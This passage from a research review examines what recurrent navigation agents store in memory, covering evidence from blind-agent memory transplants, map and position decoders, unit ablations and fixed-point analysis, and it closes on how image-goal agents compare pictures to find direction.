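The paper tests for crossings of unvisited space by measuring $D(\text{recipient}, \text{first})$ in episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average. The recipient was on average 0.32 metres from the first agent's path when going from S to T, and 0.55 metres when going from T to S. Both distances are reliably above zero but small, at one or two forward moves. The paper illustrates this kind of shortcut as walking along the hypotenuse instead of the two sides of a room. Some of the corner-cutting may come from the recipient's general tendency to head for its goal. The paper reports these distances only for recipients with the trained memory,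 so there is no control for estimating how much.

On the return trip from T to S, the recipient performed as well as on the original trip, within the margin of error. This rules out a memory that works only as a sequence of actions to replay. A chain of positions would still explain the result, because an agent can follow it in either direction. It would also explain the shortcuts in the table if it left out the loops and the recipient cut corners between positions. The transplant therefore shows that the memory holds reusable spatial information about this building, gathered on one trip, but not whether that information covers the rooms or only a simplified route through them.

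In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025), a single recurrent agent kept its memory across trips through mazes of 10 by 10 squares. It saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the start, and its paths became shorter over repeated attempts. When Li and Liu disturbed the memory dimensions that corresponded most closely to the shape of the agent's paths, path length doubled and success fell by half.

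The blind-agent study did not alter selected parts of a working agent's memory in this way. The maze result supports the view that recurrent agents act on the spatial information in their memories, although disturbing a memory can also impair an agent by putting it in an unfamiliar state. The maze agent could also see its immediate surroundings, so the experiment resembles the transplant but does not replicate it.

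### Decoding floor plans and past positions

A second line of evidence comes from the first agent's memory rather than its behaviour. Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to turn this memory into an occupancy map of 96 by 96 cells. The decoder made predictions only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited. They tested it on the agent's final memories from 5,000 episodes, in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoder.

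They scored the maps by intersection over union, the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one of them marks. The average overlap was 32.5 percent for the trained agent's memory and 12.5 percent for the memory of an untrained network led along the same paths. This measure is harsh. If two maps each mark 100 cells and share 49, the overlap is 49/151, or 32.5 percent. At 12.5 percent, they would share only about 22.

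The decoded maps included walls the agent had not touched, such as the far wall of a corridor. The decoder can guess these walls because it was trained on many buildings, so Wijmans and colleagues call the memory "necessary but not sufficient" for these maps. But knowledge of typical buildings cannot explain the 20-point gap between trained and untrained memories, because the decoders for both could learn what typical buildings look like equally well.

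An accurate record of the agent's path could also explain the gap. Every place the agent has walked is free space, and the decoder only has to fill in the area near the path. Given some knowledge of how wide corridors and rooms tend to be, it could draw much of the map from the path alone. The study compared the agent's memory with an untrained network's memory but not with a plain list of the agent's positions, so the decoded maps don't show whether the agent remembered the layout or only its route.

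The choice of decoder can change how much information is recovered from the same memory. *Grid or Nodes* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) shows this with a different kind of memory, a grid of cells around the camera in which a video-prediction model stores what it has seen. From the same memory, a linear decoder that read one cell at a time located 66 percent of the moving blocks that had left the camera's view, while a much larger decoder that read the whole grid located 89 percent. The map decoder for the blind agents was also a deep network, so its 32.5 percent does not measure how much of the map the memory contains. Comparing two memories using the same type of decoder is more informative.

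Another set of decoders estimated where the agent had been a given number of steps earlier. For 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when the decoder was given a memory from a different episode. Decoders could also predict the agent's position 10 steps ahead to some extent, but further ahead their error in metres was no better than chance. Predictions were especially inaccurate when the agent was about to double back, as would be expected, because an agent that could foresee a wasted trip would have no reason to make it.

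Past positions inside detours were harder to decode than others. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours, and that this is partly why the recipient of its memory avoids them. This is a reasonable reading, but two features of the test could produce the same pattern. Loops are less regular than ordinary stretches of path, so a decoder could find them harder to predict even from an equally good record. The study also divides each error by the distance between the past and present positions, so an error of half a metre counts five times as much for a place 1 metre away as for one 5 metres away. This tends to inflate errors for loops, because they bring the agent back to places it has been.

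If the agent does discard its detours, its final memory is unlikely to be a full record of the places it explored. Remembering a dead end is useful during the trip because the agent could walk into it again, but once the agent arrives, a record of the route that worked is enough. Training to reach one goal doesn't reward the agent for remembering a side room that someone might later want to visit.

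### The same question for agents with a depth camera

The study's title mentions only blind agents, but Wijmans and colleagues also offer their findings as an explanation for why sighted agents succeed without a built-in map. The evidence for this explanation is weak. They could not test it with the transplant, because agents with depth cameras already take nearly the shortest path and a recipient would have little room to improve. They could only repeat the map decoding, using a depth-camera agent from *DD-PPO* in Gibson buildings.

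Maps decoded from the untrained network's memory scored higher on overlap than those from the trained agent's memory, 42.9 percent against 40.1. But the trained agent's maps scored higher on class-balanced accuracy, 61.8 percent against 53.1. This measure averages the share of free cells and the share of blocked cells that the decoder labels correctly.

Such a disagreement can arise when a decoder assigns the same label to most cells. If 43 of 100 cells were free and a decoder called all of them free, its overlap would be 43 percent, but its class-balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. The untrained network's scores are close to this pattern, so its higher overlap may owe little to its memory. If so, the comparison favours the trained agent, but 61.8 percent is still not far above guessing. The paper describes the results as mixed and inconclusive. The blind agents'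 maps have only an overlap score, so they can't be checked this way.

Wijmans and colleagues conjecture that maps emerge only when the learning problem has no "trivial" solution. A camera makes a trivial solution possible, since an agent that sees a doorway can walk through it without remembering anything. They add that a sighted agent might still keep a sparser record, such as a graph of places, and get the details from its camera. Such a graph would be hard to recover with their decoder.

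Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) turned this conjecture into a training method in *Learning with a Mole*. They first consider a sighted agent that has walked around an obstacle and is now about to bump into it. When training corrects the agent, the network can learn to avoid either obstacles in its current view or obstacles recorded in memory. They argue that the first is easier to learn because it needs no information from earlier steps, so the network can discard what it saw after using it once. The training signal also has to pass back through only one step, whereas signals that pass through many steps tend to fade.

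The remedy is to add a blind helper, used only during training, that depends on the sighted agent's memory. At regular points along the sighted agent's route, the helper takes over the memory and has to reach targets 3 to 5 metres away. Training then uses the helper's errors to adjust the network that built the memory, whereas in the transplant experiment the recipient's training never affected the first agent.

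The method worked, but much of its benefit came from the additional routes. In simulated buildings, the agent trained with both the blind helper and ordinary imitation of shortest paths reached 95.5 percent of its goals. An agent trained by imitation on the same long and short routes, without the helper, reached 94.2 percent. With noise added to the images and movements, the figures were 90.9 and 89.6 percent. Both differences favor the helper, which is consistent with the argument, but they are too small to establish it on their own.

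Bono and colleagues measured how closely each agent's decoded map matched the true one and how useful it was for finding a way. To test usefulness, they picked reachable points in the building and planned routes to them on the decoded map. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had the higher overlap, 31.0 percent against 19.8 percent for the agent trained with the helper. But planning succeeded on only 37.9 percent of routes on its map, against 66.5 percent on the other agent's map. A map can match most of a room and still be useless for planning a route out of it if it shows the doorway as blocked. The overlap scores for Wijmans and colleagues' depth-camera agents are therefore little evidence of whether their memories would help anyone navigate.

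An LSTM may fail to retain a layout even when it is explicitly trained to do so. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to explore mazes for 70 seconds. They compared several kinds of memory, including an LSTM and a grid in which each cell corresponds to a place in the maze. All versions received position estimates and were also trained to reconstruct the maze's walls from memory. The versions explored similar shares of the maze, between 65.4 and 82.8 percent on average. The reconstruction error fell substantially during an episode only with the grid, from 0.33 to 0.1. The LSTM either predicted a few walls near the robot or filled free space with nonexistent walls.

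This experiment differs too much from the blind-agent study to count as a failed replication. The robot has no goal to reach, senses the height of the ground around it, and makes 50 decisions per second, so an episode has about 3,500 steps. It could explore well without retaining the maze, which agrees with the conjecture about easy solutions. But the LSTM did not learn to hold the walls in memory even though the extra objective directly rewarded it for doing so. Removing the easy solution may therefore not be enough to make a recurrent network store a layout.

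### Whether to call it a map

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. In an appendix they compare this with the stricter definition of a cognitive map that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel gave in 1978. An animal with such a map can reach a desired goal from any starting place without being told where it is starting from. The definition also refers to a brain mechanism involving cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that their agents' memories do not have all the properties this definition requires, and they make no claim about how the network stores its spatial information. They are less guarded in the main text, where they refer to "detailed maps" and suggest that cognitive maps may be a natural solution to navigation.

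The agents differ most from the stricter definition in how they get their position. A robot that builds a map normally has to estimate its position and its surroundings at the same time, and errors in one estimate worsen the other. The blind agents' sensor gives them their exact position at every step, so they only have to record where they have been and where they were blocked, in a coordinate frame that never drifts. The simulation also has no noise in the agents' movements, which Wijmans and colleagues list among their limitations.

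In one version of the transplant, the recipient received the first agent's memory and its own last action, but its position and heading readings were all zero. It had to keep track of its own movement, including any collisions. With some extra reward during training for facing the right way, it often completed trips of up to 5 metres. The return trip was easier because the recipient could make progress by turning round and walking forward. The memory is therefore of some use without the sensor, but only over distances short enough for a rough direction to help a lot.

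Agents that have to track their own position may need help learning to do so. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water in large unfamiliar arenas without a position sensor. In some experiments, the agents were also trained to predict their position relative to where they started. Agents trained without this task could not predict their position and did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. The trained agents explored an arena and later returned directly to places where they had found food. Even so, Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the agents' regular visits to their starting point as a possible way of reorienting "in the absence of an explicit spatial map".

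Some of the dispute is about what counts as a map. *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation* (2024) observes that spatial memory does not have to be a grid. A chain of remembered places could reasonably count as a sparse map. The transplant justifies calling the blind agents' memory a map in the broad sense that Wijmans and colleagues adopt, because it shows that one agent's memory of a trip helps another agent make the same trip, or its reverse, by a shorter path. The stronger claim, that the agent's memory contains a floor plan, rests mainly on the decoded maps, which the decoder's own contribution or a memory of the path could also explain. Wijmans was fairly careful about this, telling Georgia Tech that the result showed the hypothesis to be true, "or at the very least along the right direction".

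No direct replication of the study seems to have appeared by late 2026, and the later experiments described here all change the senses, the task or the training. The main uncertainty is whether the memory holds a floor plan or only a route with the detours removed. A simple test would be to give a recipient the memory of a trip from S to T and send it to a third place that the first agent had passed on a detour. A floor plan would help the recipient get there, while a route from S to T would help only as far as the point where the detour began.

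## What can be read from the memory of sighted agents

Wijmans and colleagues had mixed results decoding maps from the memory of depth-camera agents, perhaps because an agent that can look at a wall again need not remember it. Other researchers have looked for simpler information than a floor plan, such as whether the target is in view, whether the way ahead is free, or whether the agent has been in the same spot before. Given the geometry of the tasks, a record of searched areas should matter more to an object-goal agent than to a point-goal agent.

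In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used the same method to look for the same facts in both kinds of agent.

### The same decoders for two kinds of goal

The agents navigated single furnished rooms in AI2-THOR. Both kinds followed the standard design, with a 512-unit GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and a linear policy layer. The object-goal agent received the name of a category, which stayed the same throughout the episode. The point-goal agent received the distance and direction to its target, updated at every step.

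Each kind of agent came in two versions. One used a frozen ResNet, a standard image network pre-trained on photographs, and the other used a small convolutional network that was trained with the rest of the agent. Each of the four trained agents had an untrained control with a random GRU. The ResNet controls kept the pre-trained image encoder, so any difference between them and the trained ResNet agents came from what the GRU had learned to retain.

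A skilled agent rarely bumps into things or retraces its steps, so its own episodes contain few examples of either. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person steer through the rooms, exploring them fully, colliding on purpose and returning to places already visited. They made all eight networks follow these walks and recorded their GRU activations. They trained the decoders on 59 walks (about 28,000 steps) and tested them on 42 walks in other rooms (about 20,000 steps). Successive steps of a walk are similar, so the test set contains less independent data than 20,000 unrelated steps would.

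The decoders were gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Each tree tests conditions such as whether unit 10 is above a certain value, so it can detect relations that a linear decoder would miss. A separate decoder predicted each fact, such as the target's distance, direction or visibility, the agent's distance or direction from its start, or whether it had been in its current location before. Another group of decoders predicted whether the agent could reach points two, four and six grid steps away in each of twelve directions.

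A successful decoder does not reveal which units it relied on. To rank them, the study used SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP reveals the units' values to the decoder one at a time and credits each unit with the change in the prediction at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

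$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \left[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \right].$$

Here $M$ is the number of units, $R$ is one ordering of the units, $P_i^R$ is the set of units before unit $i$ in that ordering, and $f$ is the decoder's expected output given only the units in the brackets.

Suppose a decoder estimates the probability that the target is visible as 0.5 with no information, 0.8 with unit A, 0.7 with unit B, and 0.8 with both. Unit A adds 0.3 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.2. Unit B adds 0.2 when it comes first but nothing once A is known, so its score is 0.1. These scores describe how the decoder uses the units, and the agent's policy may use them quite differently.

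Dwivedi and colleagues therefore ended with an ablation. They fixed the top-ranked units at their average values, let the agent navigate by itself, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from fixing randomly chosen units. Fixing a unit this way removes the information in its variation but keeps its value within its normal range.

### What the object-goal agent retained

The object-goal agent with the ResNet succeeded in 45.8 percent of episodes, with an SPL of 0.23, while the other object-goal agent succeeded in 12.4 percent. The ResNet agent's memory also gave the best predictions of whether the target was visible, which space was reachable and which places the agent had visited. For a point two grid steps straight ahead, predicted reachability had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. Given one reachable and one blocked point, the decoder would rank the reachable one higher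 about 75 percent of the time.

The predictions got worse from the front of the agent towards its back, as expected if its memory mostly reflects the current camera image. A map of the room would also cover the space behind the agent, which the agent had usually just crossed.

The agent's distance from its starting point was only slightly more readable than in the untrained controls, and its direction from the start was no more readable. The agent had no position sensor, and the task did not require it to know where it had started. Collisions were hardly readable either, despite the deliberate bumps, whereas ten memory values were enough to detect them in the blind agents. A sighted agent can see what is blocking it, so it has less need to record the impact.

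In the ablation, fixing 10 units linked to target visibility lowered SPL more than fixing 50 random ones. Fixing more of the visibility units began to lower the success rate too. Fixing units linked to reachable space lowered SPL less and slightly raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent explored more. Fixing random units made no significant difference.

"Visibility" in this result probably means that the target is visible within 1 metre, which was the criterion for a successful episode. The study used a separate measure, the target's share of the image, for targets that were in the frame but farther away. In the paper's example, the most relevant unit was low when the agent faced the target, a bowl, from 3 metres and high at about 1 metre. The unit may therefore signal that it is time to stop. An agent without that signal would walk past its target and take longer to finish, which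 is consistent with the drop in SPL. The ablation shows that the agent depends on these units, but not whether they help it recognise the target or decide to stop.

The result for visited places would be the best evidence that the agent remembers its search, but elapsed time could explain some of it. Late in a 480-step walk around one room, the agent has already been in most places, so a memory that encoded only elapsed time would partly predict whether the current place was new. Dwivedi and colleagues did not compare their decoder with a baseline that used only elapsed time. The untrained controls rule out this explanation only if a random GRU encodes elapsed time as well as a trained one does.

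Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) did include such a comparison in a study of whole houses. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, they trained object-goal agents in Matterport3D and applied linear decoders to their memories. The decoders could partly read the elapsed time and the largest share of the image that the goal category had filled so far. They could hardly read how long the agent had spent in its current area, what type of room it was in, or how far away the goal was. The R² for distance was at best about 0.1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The step number alone predicted both the time spent in the area and the type of room better than any of the memories did. Linear decoders can miss information that boosted trees would find, so the two studies do not contradict each other, but Ye and colleagues' results make elapsed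 time a serious alternative explanation.

### What the point-goal agent retained

The point-goal agents were much better at their task. The ResNet version succeeded in 92.5 percent of episodes and the other in 87.8 percent. The decoders could read the target's distance and direction from all the point-goal networks, including the untrained ones. This is unsurprising, because the networks receive both values as input at every step.

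Surprisingly, the decoder could also tell from the untrained networks' activations which nearby points the agent could reach, in every direction. To find out why, the experimenters replaced one input at a time. When they replaced the goal signal with random noise, reachable space was again easier to decode in front of the agent than behind it. In the ResNet version, a trained GRU did no better than a random one, so the pre-trained image features already contained what the decoder needed.

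When a black image replaced the camera view, the pattern reversed, and the space behind the agent became easier to read. The paper's explanation is that a change in the target's distance, which a point-goal agent receives as its goal signal, shows that the agent has moved, so the place it came from must be free. If the distance falls from 3 metres to 2.75 as the agent walks towards the target, a decoder can infer from these two numbers that the square behind the agent is walkable, even if the memory contains no map.

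The agent's distance from its start could be read from the memory of the trained point-goal agents but not from that of their controls. It is doubtful that this is a record of progress, because the unit that contributed most to the prediction had a variance of only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ over all test walks. A decision tree can split on differences this small, but the agent's linear policy layer would barely respond to them.

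Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the decoder combined such near-constant units with units for the target's distance. In principle, the target's initial and current distances limit how far the agent can be from its starting point. If the target was 4 metres away at the start and is 1 metre away now, the agent must be between 3 and 5 metres from where it began.

The ablations, run on the 87.8 percent agent, support this reading. Fixing 50 units linked to the distance from the start brought success and SPL almost to zero, and the agent wandered until the 500-step limit. But 6 of those 50 units were also among the top 50 for the target's distance, and fixing only those 6 still caused a drastic drop. Fixing 50 units linked to reachable space, or 50 random ones, had almost no effect.

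Those six units may simply relay the current distance rather than hold a memory in the usual sense. The GRU is the only path from the goal input to the policy, so holding such units at fixed values would stop the current distance from reaching the policy. The same ambiguity affects other recurrent agents. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) describes a drone agent whose own position could be read from its memory with a score of 0.80 to 0.86. Its next action was the most readable, at 0.91, because the policy layer chooses the action from that same memory.

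The point-goal agent also needed information that was not on the list of facts. In an appendix, Dwivedi and colleagues held constant units that were not relevant to any of the facts their decoders could read. Doing this to half of these units lowered the point-goal agent's success from 87.9 to 57.8 percent and its SPL from 0.714 to 0.314. The object-goal agent's success fell only from 45.5 to 41.9 percent. Some of this damage may come from disturbing so many units at once, but Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the units probably encode facts they did not test.

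### How far the two agents can be compared

The shared design makes this a better comparison than one between separate papers. The agents had the same basic network, trained with the same software for the same number of steps, and followed the same walks. However, their inputs differed in more than the type of goal. The point-goal agent's input changed with every move and so contained information about its own motion, while the object-goal agent's input never changed. If the distance from the start can be read from one memory but not the other, the extra sensor could be the whole reason. Giving the object-goal agent a position sensor, as Ye and colleagues did, would have separated the effect of the sensor from that of the goal type.

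The recorded memories are also somewhat artificial. The person kept exploring after passing the target, where a trained agent would have stopped, so the networks received image sequences they would seldom have produced themselves. Their memories could lack information on these walks that they hold on the agents' own routes, or hold information that they lack there. The ablations avoid this problem because the agents navigated by themselves, although the units to hold fixed were still chosen from the recordings.

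The main limitation of these conclusions is that the agents were tested in single rooms. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that point-goal agents rely less on vision, and suggest this may be why they do well in unfamiliar rooms. But an agent that knows the direction of its target seldom needs a long detour in a single room. The *DD-PPO* agents needed a camera on long routes through whole buildings, so the conclusion does not apply to houses. Single-room tests also cannot show whether an object-goal agent remembers which rooms it has searched. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison in houses or with stronger agents.

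### How long a memory lasts

Decoders test only for facts that an experimenter has thought of. Ye and colleagues also used a method that needs no such list, called fixed-point analysis. They looked for states in which the memory would stay almost unchanged if the input were constant. Near such a state $h$, a small disturbance $\Delta h$ follows an approximately linear rule,

$$\Delta h_{t+1} \approx J\,\Delta h_t,$$

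where the matrix $J$ describes how each unit's next value depends on the current values of all the units. The eigenvalues of $J$ give the rates at which different components of the disturbance fade. A component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor $|\lambda|$ at every step, and its time constant,

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\log |\lambda|} \right|,$$

is the number of steps it takes to fall to about 37 percent of its size. With an eigenvalue of 0.9 this takes 9.5 steps, and with 0.99 it takes about 100. Counting the components with long time constants gives a rough measure of how much the network can retain and for how long.

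The agents in this study had several parallel GRUs of 196 units each. Most of the GRUs had an additional training task, such as predicting future observations or working out which actions led from one view to another. One was trained to predict how many new areas the agent would enter over the next 16 steps, which requires some record of where the agent has already been. Across six agents, this GRU usually had the largest number of long-lasting components, and it was the only kind that had more than a GRU without an additional task. The number of components lasting over 100 steps tended to grow during training.

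These results suggest that a GRU retains information for longer when its training task requires it, but they do not show what that information is. The analysis also holds the input at its average, while a moving agent receives a new image at every step. In all the GRUs except the one that predicted new areas, abrupt changes in the input were closely associated with abrupt changes in the memory. A component that would last 100 steps under constant input may therefore disappear sooner when the agent moves.

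In simpler tasks, researchers have found fixed points arranged in a line or a ring, and this arrangement reveals what quantity the network stores. In Ye and colleagues' agents, the fixed points extended over about 20 dimensions and fitted no known pattern. The team also tried to control the agent's representation of time by removing the direction in memory from which they had decoded it, but the result was unstable.

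### Facts that an agent has no reason to keep

Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, used questions in English to decode agents' memory. The agents explored an L-shaped room and earned a reward for each object they visited. At the end of an episode, a separate network received the agent's memory and a question such as "What shape is the green object?", and had to answer in one word. Training this network did not alter the agent.

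An agent with an ordinary LSTM visited every object, but its memory was almost useless for answering questions. A decoder given this memory was right 31 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for a decoder that received only the questions and could learn which answers were common. Both scored 4 percent on questions about shape, and larger decoders did not help.

When the agent also had to predict its future camera images in detail, overall accuracy rose to 60 percent and accuracy on shape to 72 percent. Training it instead to distinguish the true future view from views taken in other episodes helped it explore but left accuracy at 32 percent. Seeing an object and being rewarded for reaching it were therefore not enough to make the agent store what the object looked like.

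These agents had no point, object or image goal, but the result is relevant to object-goal agents. An agent looking for a refrigerator gains nothing from remembering the sofa it passes, unless the sofa helps it search. Consistent with this, *GOAT-Bench* (2024) reports that erasing a sighted agent's memory between successive goals in the same building lowered its success rate only from 16.8 to 14.9 percent.

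### Which frame the memory uses

Separate decoders can test whether a memory uses egocentric or start-frame coordinates, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied them to recurrent agents they had trained to find food and water. The arenas measured 96 by 96 squares, and the agent saw only the 9 by 11 squares around it. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions, either relative to its starting point or relative to its body. They used the first three quarters of each episode for training and the rest for testing.

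The decoders beat chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and in the future when they used start-based coordinates, but not when they used body-based ones. This advantage for the allocentric frame depended on an extra training task, in which the agents predicted their position relative to the start. Without that task, start-based decoding also fell to chance.

A linear decoder is also a poor test of the egocentric frame, because a weighted sum cannot perform the rotation from start-frame coordinates. A memory could hold the agent's position and heading, which are enough to compute egocentric coordinates, and still fail this test. The arenas also had the same orientation in every episode, so they shared a set of axes that indoor agents lack unless a sensor provides them. The agents received no goal location, so the result concerns the frame for their own position and does not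 show which frame they would use for a goal.

Li and Liu provide stronger evidence that a memory affects behaviour, but less evidence about its reference frame. Their maze agents, with a GRU of 128 units, reached the goal in 96 percent of 10,000 unseen mazes. Li and Liu turned each path into a small grey-scale image and looked for patterns in the GRU that varied together with patterns in these images. The ten strongest pairs all had correlations above 0.8. For untrained networks, the text reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, although a figure shows high values for the first few pairs.

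The finding that disturbing these patterns doubled path length and halved success comes from the paper's introduction, but the detailed results describe a somewhat different experiment. Normally, the agent took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When Li and Liu gave it a memory state that belonged to the best route, it took about 50, and it still took about 50 when they kept only the path-linked patterns and randomised everything else. When they randomised the path-linked patterns instead, it took about 250 again. The useful information was in those patterns, but losing it returned the agent to its normal performance instead of making it worse.

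In these mazes, the agent moves up, down, left or right and has no heading. A map centred on the agent and a map fixed to the maze therefore differ only by a shift. Li and Liu found states arranged in a ring according to the direction of the path, which suggests that the memory represents direction. But the experiment cannot show whether that direction is relative to the agent's body or to the maze, because the agent never turns.

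The most direct test of a goal direction used a model with neither a camera nor a body. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to continue taxi routes through Manhattan. Its input is a sequence of symbols for the starting point, the destination and the turns taken so far. They found a pattern of activity, which they call a goal compass, that gives the direction from the current intersection to the destination with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

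When they then set the compass to a chosen direction, the model's next 12 moves followed that direction, again with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. The compass therefore guides the route, while other activity represents the streets. The compass's reference frame is mixed, because its origin moves with the taxi but its axes stay fixed to the map.

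The taxi model learned one city during training and stores it in its weights, much like the blind agents that memorised a single building. An indoor agent in an unfamiliar house has no such map, so the taxi model's compass is not evidence about what that agent's memory contains. The same method would still transfer to indoor agents. When an agent turns on the spot, the goal's egocentric direction changes but its direction in the start frame does not. Researchers could decode both directions before and after the turn, then alter each to see which one the agent follows. This would directly test which frame the agent uses for the goal. For a point-goal agent, the test would work only if the input did not already supply the answer, as the input to Dwivedi and colleagues' agents did.

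Beckmann and colleagues also found that a model can make navigation errors even when it has a map. On unusually long trips, the model made an impossible turn in 8.5 percent of rides, although the correct intersection was readable from its activity 99 percent of the time. In most of these errors, the signal for the current intersection had weakened, and activity for other intersections promoted a turn that did not exist. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interfering activity made impossible turns much less likely.

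### Models that follow instructions

Several studies from 2026 apply decoders to navigation systems built on large pre-trained models, which usually receive their goal as an instruction in words. *LCLA* (2026) trains a network to predict the internal code of a teacher that has the exact geometry of the scene. A linear decoder recovered the relative position of the goal from the teacher's code with an R² of 1.000, but from the predicted code the R² was close to zero. When both codes were passed through the same action layers, the resulting actions still matched on whether to steer left or right 84.3 percent of the time. The predicted code evidently carried useful information about where to go, though not as coordinates that a linear decoder could extract, so a low decoding score does not show that the information is absent. The low score for goal distance in Ye and colleagues' agents could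 have a similar cause.

Decoding can also be approximate. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), decoders reconstructed maps of small grid worlds from a language model's activations. The decoders marked the goal's true square in 83 to 99 percent of cases, but often marked neighbouring squares as well. Their top prediction was on average less than two squares from the goal, even on 15 by 15 grids.

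*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) raises the opposite possibility to *LCLA*'s, that a model may encode the information it needs but not use it when choosing an action. The study therefore adds patterns to the model's activations and observes how its actions change. Adding these patterns helped the model recover from navigation errors on a real robot in unfamiliar conditions, without retraining.

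## How image-goal agents get direction from a picture

An image-goal agent has to find the direction of its goal by comparing the goal picture with its current view. Until 2025, published results conflicted on whether an agent can learn this comparison from navigation rewards alone.

In *FGPrompt*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a small network entirely by reinforcement learning, and versions of it reached 90 to 92 percent of the goals in new Gibson buildings. In *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation Through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) argued that it is hard to learn to compare pictures from reward alone. Their agent, DEBiT, learned to compare pictures before it learned to navigate, and reached about 94 percent of the goals. Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs and several others under identical conditions to see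 what explained the differences in performance. Two of the study's three authors had also worked on DEBiT.

### Direction comes from matching parts of the pictures

Suppose the goal picture shows a lamp in its centre, and the agent sees the same lamp towards the right edge of its view. In a picture 128 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, an object $x$ pixels from the centre lies at an angle of

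$$\alpha = \arctan(x/64).$$

If the lamp is 37 pixels right of the centre, the agent has to turn 30 degrees right to face it as the goal camera did. If the lamp also looks half as large as in the goal picture, the agent is about twice as far from it as the camera was, so it should probably move closer. A single similarity score for the two pictures could show that the lamp is in view, but not how far it is from the centre or how much its size differs.

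One of Sun and colleagues' designs shows how much this local detail matters. For each feature $z$ of the current view, the network computes a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ from the goal picture and replaces $z$ with $\gamma z + \beta$. This can strengthen the parts of the view relevant to the goal. When $\gamma$ and $\beta$ came from detailed feature maps of the goal picture, the agent succeeded in 77.3 percent of episodes. When each map was first averaged over the whole picture, which removes information about where features are, success fell to 32.0 percent.

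Qin and colleagues tested the comparison more directly by giving the policy only similarity scores and no description of either picture. With two scores, one each for the left and right halves of the pictures, the agent succeeded in 22.6 percent of episodes. An agent that received full descriptions of both pictures, encoded separately, succeeded in 16.2 percent. Dividing each picture into 16 regions and comparing only regions in the same position raised success to 53.6 percent. Comparing every region of one picture with every region of the other, which gives 256 scores, raised it to 79.4 percent. This lets the agent match a lamp in the centre of one picture with a lamp at the edge of the other.

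### Four ways to combine the pictures

Monaci and colleagues compared four designs for the encoder that processes both pictures. In separate encoding, also called late fusion, two networks each turn one picture into a list of numbers, and the agent receives both lists. The lists can describe what each picture shows, but the lamp's exact position may be lost before the agent compares them.

Channel stacking combines the two pictures before any processing. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so stacking two pictures of 112 by 112 pixels gives one input with six values per pixel. A convolutional network applies small filters to this input. Each filter covers the same area of both pictures, so it can easily detect that they agree at that position. Matching a lamp in the centre of one picture with a lamp at the edge of the other requires deeper layers, where each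 unit covers a larger area.

Space-to-depth, which can be added to either of these designs, rearranges each block of 4 by 4 pixels into a single position with 16 times as many values. The stacked input becomes 28 by 28 positions with 96 values each, and a filter three positions wide covers 12 pixels instead of 3. Computer-vision researchers introduced it to save memory, and the FGPrompt network included it. Monaci and colleagues asked whether it also helped the network match distant parts of the pictures.

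Cross-attention compares patches directly, wherever they are. The network computes a query $q_i$ for each patch of one picture and a key $k_j$ for each patch of the other. The weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each 112-pixel picture has 49 patches, and the network compares all 2,401 pairs in one layer. A patch showing the lamp can give most of its weight to the lamp in the other picture, even on the opposite side.

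DEBiT uses cross-attention. Bono and colleagues first trained its encoder to fill in hidden parts of one picture using another picture of the same scene. They then trained it to estimate relative pose and visibility, which is how much of the goal picture appears in the current view. Finally, they froze this encoder and trained the rest of the agent with reinforcement learning, including a second, smaller encoder that receives only the current view and can detect free space.

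Work on robots also provides evidence against separate encoding. *ViNT* (2023), a navigation model for several kinds of robot, did poorly when the current and goal pictures were encoded separately, and its developers concluded that the relative features between them matter. Newer systems still combine the pictures early. *RoamFlow* (2026), for example, feeds both pictures into one encoder together. *G$^2$WAM* (2026) also gives the agent the goal's direction, distance and relative heading, so its navigation results cannot show whether an agent can get direction from the picture alone.

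### Success with and without sliding

All the agents in Monaci and colleagues' comparison had the same recurrent memory. They trained for 500 million steps in 72 Gibson buildings and were tested in 14 others, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Each agent was trained and tested under the same sliding setting. In the table, ResNet9 is a small convolutional network and ViT is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches.

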